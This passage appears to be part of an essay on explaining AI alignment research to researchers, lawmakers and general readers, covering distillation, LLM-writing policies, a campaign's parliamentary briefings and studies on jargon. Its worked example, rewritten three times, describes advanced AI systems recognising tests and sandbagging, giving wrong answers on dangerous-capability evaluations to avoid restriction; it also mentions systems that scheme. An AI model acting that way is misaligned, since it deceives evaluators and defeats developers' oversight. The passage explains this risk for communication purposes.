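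All of this is personal experience, and it doesn't rule out the curse of knowledge. Wentworth also says many alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas, which extra time might not fix. Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly on the inner workings of AI models, considers the illusion of transparency a key challenge. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he warns that after months on a project, everything feels obvious to its authors. But he also says many researchers treat writing as an afterthought because they find it less fun than research. Both problems could easily affect the same paper.

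A reader's questions can help distinguish gaps the author hadn't noticed from gaps the author knew about. Pointing out an unnoticed gap should usually be enough to get it filled, as long as filling it is quick. An author who already knew about the gap, as Wentworth did, needs time or help more than feedback.

### When a second person explains better

Someone who has recently learned a subject may explain it better than an expert. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, had experts and beginners give novices instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones. A distiller who has just struggled through a paper may remember where an example would have helped.

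This advantage probably fades, since Wieman's physics students forgot their own misconceptions within months. An adjunct distiller who spends a year with the same team could likewise stop noticing its jargon. It would make sense for distillers to write down what confuses them while they are still learning.

A newcomer can also understand too little to explain an idea well. Olah and Carter don't think researchers can hand distillation to less skilled non-experts, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much understanding as the original discovery. Someone without that understanding could tidy every sentence of a proof without seeing which step makes it work. An adjunct can at least ask the researcher, but an independent distiller may not be able to.

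Some commenters didn't want to separate distillation from research. One observed that trying to explain a result may reveal that it is wrong, which is original research. A mathematician warned against expecting less explanation from researchers. In enumerative geometry, one of this mathematician's two fields, poor and incomplete explanations are standard. People there sometimes move faster because of this, but they leave gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of trouble later, and they miss critical points they would have found by writing out the details.

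The original researcher can check whether a distillation is accurate, but is a poor judge of whether it is clear. To test clarity, another commenter suggested watching someone from the target audience read the draft and think out loud, either in person or on a video call. The writer then sees where the reader gets stuck, including places the reader might have forgotten by the end. This method is less good at catching readers who confidently misunderstand, as many of Lau and colleagues' listeners did, unless the writer also asks them to apply the idea to a new case.

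### What followed the call

Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall set up a six-week course, which Hallgren introduced in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*. Groups of three or four would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation useful, three weeks producing one, and a final week reviewing how it had gone. The organisers said they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. One applicant thought people should start writing in the first week, because they would learn most from feedback. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, invited people to a "distillation hackathon" with prizes and a chance of being considered for fellowships. There were also distillation contests.

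The results disappointed a LessWrong user who later reviewed Wentworth's post. The reviewer thought some of the distillations were great but many were "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at seeing "distillation" in a title. The reviewer explained that people naturally write distillations while learning a subject, so most of the writers weren't skilled yet. Wentworth had asked for people who would invest in the skill, and a contest doesn't automatically produce them. The reviewer gave no figures, but the account fits Olah and Carter's view that distillers need training and reliable jobs.

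Beginners can still benefit from writing distillations. One researcher who had spent months on explanatory writing suspected they had learned more from it than any reader would. But when all these exercises are posted on the same website, readers have to look through the weak ones to find a good one.

People also disagree about whether "distillation" is a good word. In chemistry, distilling something concentrates it, and one commenter pointed out that this suggests a dense proof with almost no English in it, when learners need examples, diagrams and the same point made several ways. This commenter preferred "pedagogy", and another thought the work was more like "dilution". Someone else defended "distillation" because a distiller takes out the jargon and leaves the main ideas. Critics of "pedagogy" say it also covers matters such as how long a lecture should run before a break. Machine learning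 researchers already use "distillation" for training one model on another's outputs. The organisers at AISafety.info had to explain in their guide for participants that "distillation hackathon" and "write-a-thon" meant the same event.

People disagree about the word "distillation" partly because they are unsure what the work involves. LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page defines it as making a complex subject easier to understand. Hallgren, in *The benefits of distillation in research*, defines it as reorganising existing ideas into a new perspective, and thinks the result may be a set of open questions. *What are your favorite examples of distillation* tries to explain how it differs from pedagogy, but admits to not having "distilled the difference". A contest judge who wanted an accessible lesson and one who wanted a new perspective could easily pick different winners. One sceptic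 asked why alignment researchers couldn't get by with "writing", "teaching" and "explaining", and in most cases "explaining" would do.

### Who does the explaining now

Olah and Carter's essay appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal meant for this kind of work. It stopped publishing in 2021, largely because of burnout, according to *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025). Each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert, and academic careers rarely reward such work. The people who ran *Distill* were unusually alert to what readers need, so the curse of knowledge probably didn't cause its closure.

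Many researchers still explain their own work. Nanda advises them, only half joking, to divide their time on a paper about equally among the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else, because so many readers never get past the early parts. This applies Olah and Carter's reasoning to a single paper, since an hour of work does the most good on the pages where readers spend the most time. He also suggests describing the project aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back.

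One of the first questions under Wentworth's post was when language models could start to do distillation. Two years later, LessWrong tried a limited version called JargonBot, which used a model to find terms in a draft that readers might not know and write definitions for the author to approve or edit. This helps with the curse of knowledge because authors don't have to spot the terms themselves. But an author who can't imagine needing a definition may not approve it, and the team member who announced the feature worried that authors would approve too few definitions for intermediate readers. The team member also thought the models of 2024 were good at explaining simple things and poor at showing how large ideas fit together, though newer models have made that judgment out of date.

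Some alignment researchers now use models to write whole posts. In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced that authors must put text that a model has written or substantially edited in a labelled block. The LessWrong team wants readers to be able to treat a post as a statement of what its author thinks, and warns that a model's rewording can change the meaning without the author noticing. Nanda replied that a model had helped substantially with several of his widely read posts. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. Members of the team told him that his posts were fine as they stood.

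Moderators of the EA Forum (2026), where people in the effective altruism movement also discuss AI risk, chose automatic labels instead, based on a detector's estimate of how much of a post is AI-written. They had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained no more than a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. In Olah and Carter's terms, the writer of such a post puts almost no effort into explaining (*a*), while every reader still spends effort on understanding (*b*) and gets very little from it.

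Readers can also ask a model to explain a paper to them, starting from whatever they already know. A written distillation can't adapt to each reader like this. But someone new to a subject will have trouble noticing when the model gets the paper wrong, and the author doesn't review a private explanation as they would a JargonBot definition.

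## Plain language and less jargon for readers outside the field

Few lawmakers will read an alignment paper, even with an AI model to explain it. They are more likely to hear about alignment in a meeting with someone who wants their support. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes dozens of these meetings. Leticia García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

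### Briefing parliamentarians

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed over 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks like drafting a speech. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Most members wanted to learn more but had little time, and an MP typically has only three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents.

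In her advice on explaining AI, García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 post on explainers who go back too few steps. She tells campaigners to assume no prior knowledge, to replace terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with a plain description of what each one refers to, and to explain how AI systems work before mentioning that some of them can scheme. According to her, a system only has to infer correctly that the strategy its developer intended isn't the one that best serves its long-term goals in order to scheme, though some people assume it has to be conscious or evil.

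She also likes short phrases that parliamentarians can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built". That phrase condenses the first step of the shutdown argument, about training, into five words. Like any of Pinker's chunks, it helps only people who have already heard the explanation.

Sometimes the obstacle was a disagreement rather than a missing concept. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop it from developing a system with unacceptable risks. This person had understood the warning but disagreed about company boards, so a plainer account of AI wouldn't have helped. García Martínez suggests asking such people whether boards always manage to prevent harm.

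One in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, although staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". In a second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports 140 introductory briefings and over 100 supporters by February 2026. The ratio of these numbers isn't a success rate, because 14 of the briefings were for staff alone and some people ControlAI had never contacted got involved.

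The figures also can't show that plain language won the support, because nobody briefed a comparable group of parliamentarians in technical language. The person reporting the results, García Martínez, is an advocate for the campaign, and even she names several other causes. Once ControlAI had 40 to 50 supporters, those supporters began introducing her team to colleagues. More constituents were emailing their MPs, and deepfakes had made the harms of AI harder to ignore. The briefings also relied heavily on famous names.

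### Citing experts instead of explaining

If García Martínez simply says that AI poses a risk of extinction, the listener asks how, and she doesn't think a policy adviser has the standing to answer convincingly. So she starts by quoting a 2023 statement in which Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies said that reducing this risk should be a global priority. She shows the parliamentarian the list of signatories and watches them read it. Some remark that even Bill Gates is there. She explains why these people are worried only after that.

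A parliamentarian who trusts the signatories can skip the inferential steps and accept their conclusion without knowing how anyone trains an AI system. This is often reasonable, since people take most of what they believe about medicines and bridges on trust, and an MP with four staff can't check the whole argument. The list of signatories also makes listeners less likely to think a speaker who makes a strange claim is a fool, which is a worry Yudkowsky raises.

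A list of names is little use when experts disagree, or when a parliamentarian has to choose between two proposals for regulation. Some parliamentarians object that company heads talk up AI to attract investment. García Martínez answers that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak about it. This is a fair reply about motives, but it doesn't explain to the listener how AI could cause an extinction.

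ControlAI's 77-word campaign statement takes the same approach. It opens with the Nobel Prize winners and asserts that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". It uses almost entirely ordinary words but gives no reason for the claim. Supporters may well have understood the reasons in their briefings, but we can't tell from their signatures. García Martínez wants parliamentarians to be able to say in their own words why they joined. Asking a sample of them to do so would test the explanation much better than counting signatures.

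### One sentence, rewritten twice

Suppose a specialist writes this in a note for a parliamentary committee:

> Situationally aware frontier models may sandbag dangerous-capability evals, so low scores are weak evidence of safety.

The sentence has 16 words, and a lawmaker would probably stumble over half of them. "Frontier models" are the most advanced AI systems, "situationally aware" here means able to recognise a test, "sandbag" means do badly on purpose, and "evals" are tests. Replacing only the terms gives 22 words:

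> Advanced AI systems that know when people are testing them may hide dangerous abilities, so low scores are weak evidence of safety.

Anyone can read this, but a sceptical listener will wonder why software would hide anything. "Know" and "hide" may even make things worse, because they suggest a conscious liar, much as "scheme" does. Changing the vocabulary again won't fix the problem, because the listener needs the steps that the specialist left out:

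> Before developers release an advanced AI system, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They take a low score as a sign that it is safe to release. But developers train these systems instead of programming each response, so a system can behave in ways that nobody planned. Tests also tend to look different from ordinary use, and some systems can tell the two apart. Suppose a system has learned to pursue some goal, and a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. Giving wrong answers could then help it reach the goal, and doing so requires no feelings or malice. A low score may therefore mean that the system lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and didn't use it.

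This version has 139 words, more than six times as many as the second. Most of the extra words explain what the tests are for, why a system might do something nobody planned, and how wrong answers could serve a goal.

Removing jargon and closing inferential distance solve different problems, and some readers need only one. An engineer who trains AI systems for other purposes might only need to know what "sandbag" means. A lawmaker could probably handle all the technical terms in the original if the writer defined them and included the steps of the argument.

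However, the steps take time. The long version lasts about a minute when read aloud, which is easy to fit into a 45-minute briefing. But it supports only one claim and is nearly twice as long as ControlAI's whole campaign statement.

### Experiments on general readers

Researchers who study simpler wording often ask readers how they feel about a text without testing what they learned from it. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, uses ratings and readability scores as its main outcomes. A reader can like a text, trust its author or feel well informed without understanding it.

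Hillary Shulman and colleagues had 650 American adults read three paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, written either with or without jargon. In the version with jargon, the surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction". In the plain version, programming made its movements "more precise and less shaky". According to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), people who read the jargon were less interested in science afterwards and felt less informed and less qualified to discuss it. Half of them could see a definition by holding the mouse over a term, but this made no difference. Shulman concluded that definitions don't help because jargon makes readers feel that the message isn't for them.

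The design doesn't support such a general conclusion. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill et al., 2019) gives more detail about the same participants. Each paragraph had ten jargon terms in three sentences, and readers saw definitions only if they looked for them. Ease of reading averaged 4.57 out of 7 with jargon and 5.27 without, whether or not definitions were available, but people with access to definitions were somewhat more supportive of the technologies. Bullock and colleagues didn't measure comprehension, so their results show that dense jargon puts people off, not that people learn less from it.

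Readers' motivation may matter too. *Don't dumb it down*, an experiment on messages about COVID-19, found that jargon did not make the messages feel harder to read. *Health authorities' health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, a review that includes this result, suggests that people make more effort when the risk is urgent.

Google researchers tested understanding more directly in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025). They used Gemini models to simplify 31 texts while trying not to lose information. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people with no background in the subject to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each text. People who read the simplified versions answered 48.2% correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. Random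 guessing would have scored 20%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers but only 3.8 for news about aerospace and computing. People who read the simplified versions also did better when they had to answer without looking back at the text.

Readers of the simplified texts also felt more confident and found the task easier. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension, and it rose even for biology and literature, which they don't list among the subjects where accuracy improved. Google was also testing its own model, and the participants, paid by a survey platform, may have rushed. This is still the best evidence here that simpler wording can improve readers' understanding as well as their mood.

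Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, looked first at how scientists simplify their own work. The journal *PNAS* asks authors for an abstract and a short "significance statement" written for scientists in other fields, not for the public. Across 34,584 papers, everyday words made up about 70% of the statements and 68% of the abstracts. The intended audience may explain why the difference is so small, though Pinker might attribute it to the curse of knowledge. When Markowitz gave GPT-4 the same instructions and a sample of the abstracts, everyday words made up about 76% of the statements it wrote.

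Markowitz then had 250 people read five statements each, some by the papers' authors and some by GPT-4. People summarised the research more accurately after reading GPT-4's simpler versions, according to two language models that graded the summaries. They also did better on multiple-choice questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. They thought the scientists behind the simpler statements were slightly less intelligent. In an earlier experiment with 274 people, readers had found the scientists behind simple statements more trustworthy, but there was no significant difference in trust in the second experiment, which used a larger set of texts.

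Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, showed 150 people without medical training plain summaries of scientific papers, some written by people and some by a language model. Readers rated the two kinds similarly, and readability formulas favoured the model's, but people answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. This comparison includes responses that failed the researchers' checks on attention and reading time. The results may differ from Markowitz's because the human summaries in this study were meant for lay readers, which made them harder for the model to improve on.

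In a stricter subset of the responses, Guo and colleagues found that people scored better on summaries they thought supplied the necessary background. But better scores also went with higher ratings for simplicity, coherence and every other quality, so this is only weak evidence that restoring missing steps helps.

Making readers feel that they understand is much easier than improving their understanding. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, ran two randomised experiments with 500 people each, on explanations of treatment software for insomnia and smoking. In the insomnia experiment, people rated their own understanding from 0 to 4. The average rose from 1.29 to 1.61 among those who read the simplified text, and from 1.34 to 1.38 among those who read the manufacturer's. The simplified text also had a clearer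 layout, and the researchers didn't ask any factual questions to check what people had understood.

Jargon can produce a similar illusion. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people for *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. Some participants read a circular explanation of how scented candles might cause bladder cancer, which said only that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate. Adding jargon such as "base excision repair", one way cells mend their DNA, made circular explanations like this one more satisfying. Even invented terms such as "dryholysis" had this effect. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo think people assume that the jargon fills the gap in a circular explanation. The effect shrank when people had to answer a follow-up question or explain the phenomenon themselves. A lawmaker might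 similarly be more impressed by the 16-word sentence about sandbagging than by the 22-word one, until asked to explain what it means.

Plain language may make readers too sure of themselves. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes earlier work in which people read medical arguments with the technical terms either left in or translated. Readers of the easier versions agreed with the arguments more, felt surer of their judgment and were less interested in consulting an expert. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, a study of 1,192 people, did not replicate these drawbacks and found that avoiding jargon made authors seem more honest and well-meaning.

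None of these experiments used a text about AI alignment. The large gain for biomedical papers may not carry over, because alignment arguments often use everyday words like "goal" and depend on a long chain of unfamiliar ideas. The gains are also weak evidence of how well current models simplify text, since Google used Gemini 1.5 and Markowitz used GPT-4.

### When to keep a technical term

Experts have good reasons to use jargon with one another. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* calls it shorthand for complex ideas and advises against removing all of it. Saying "sandbag" instead of "do badly on a test on purpose" saves a lot of words in a meeting where the idea comes up 20 times. Pinker criticizes jargon that has no such benefit.

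A technical term can also be more precise than its replacement. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that readers from various scientific fields preferred a model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But the summaries lost precision when they replaced terms such as "NP-hard" with generic phrases. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and a reader can't learn that from "very difficult".

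Replacing a technical term with a familiar word can also mislead outsiders, as "scheme" does. Some technical terms mislead them too. For example, an outsider may think "sandbag" has something to do with floods.

Writers can often keep a technical term and explain it. In Google's study, Gemini did this with a description of a lung disease, the passage that produced the largest gain. It kept "immunomodulatory factors" and added that these are "substances that control the immune system". The passage grew from 90 words to 115, and the share of correct answers to one question rose by 38 percentage points. Gemini also simplified most of the other sentences, so the definitions alone may not explain the gain.

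The new version also had faults. It replaced "increasingly recognized" with "becoming more common", although doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. It gave "both obstructive and restrictive problems" as the reason lung volume stays about the same, but didn't explain that emphysema tends to enlarge the lungs while scarring shrinks them, so a reader could answer the question correctly without knowing why the volume stays the same.

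It makes sense to keep a term the reader will meet again. Parliamentarians will hear "frontier AI" from officials and company lobbyists, so they need to know what it means, but they can probably do without "situationally aware". "Researchers call this sandbagging" would add only four words to the long version of the specialist's sentence. Giving the term after explaining the idea seems less likely to put readers off than opening with it, though Shulman's team tested only definitions that readers had to look up.
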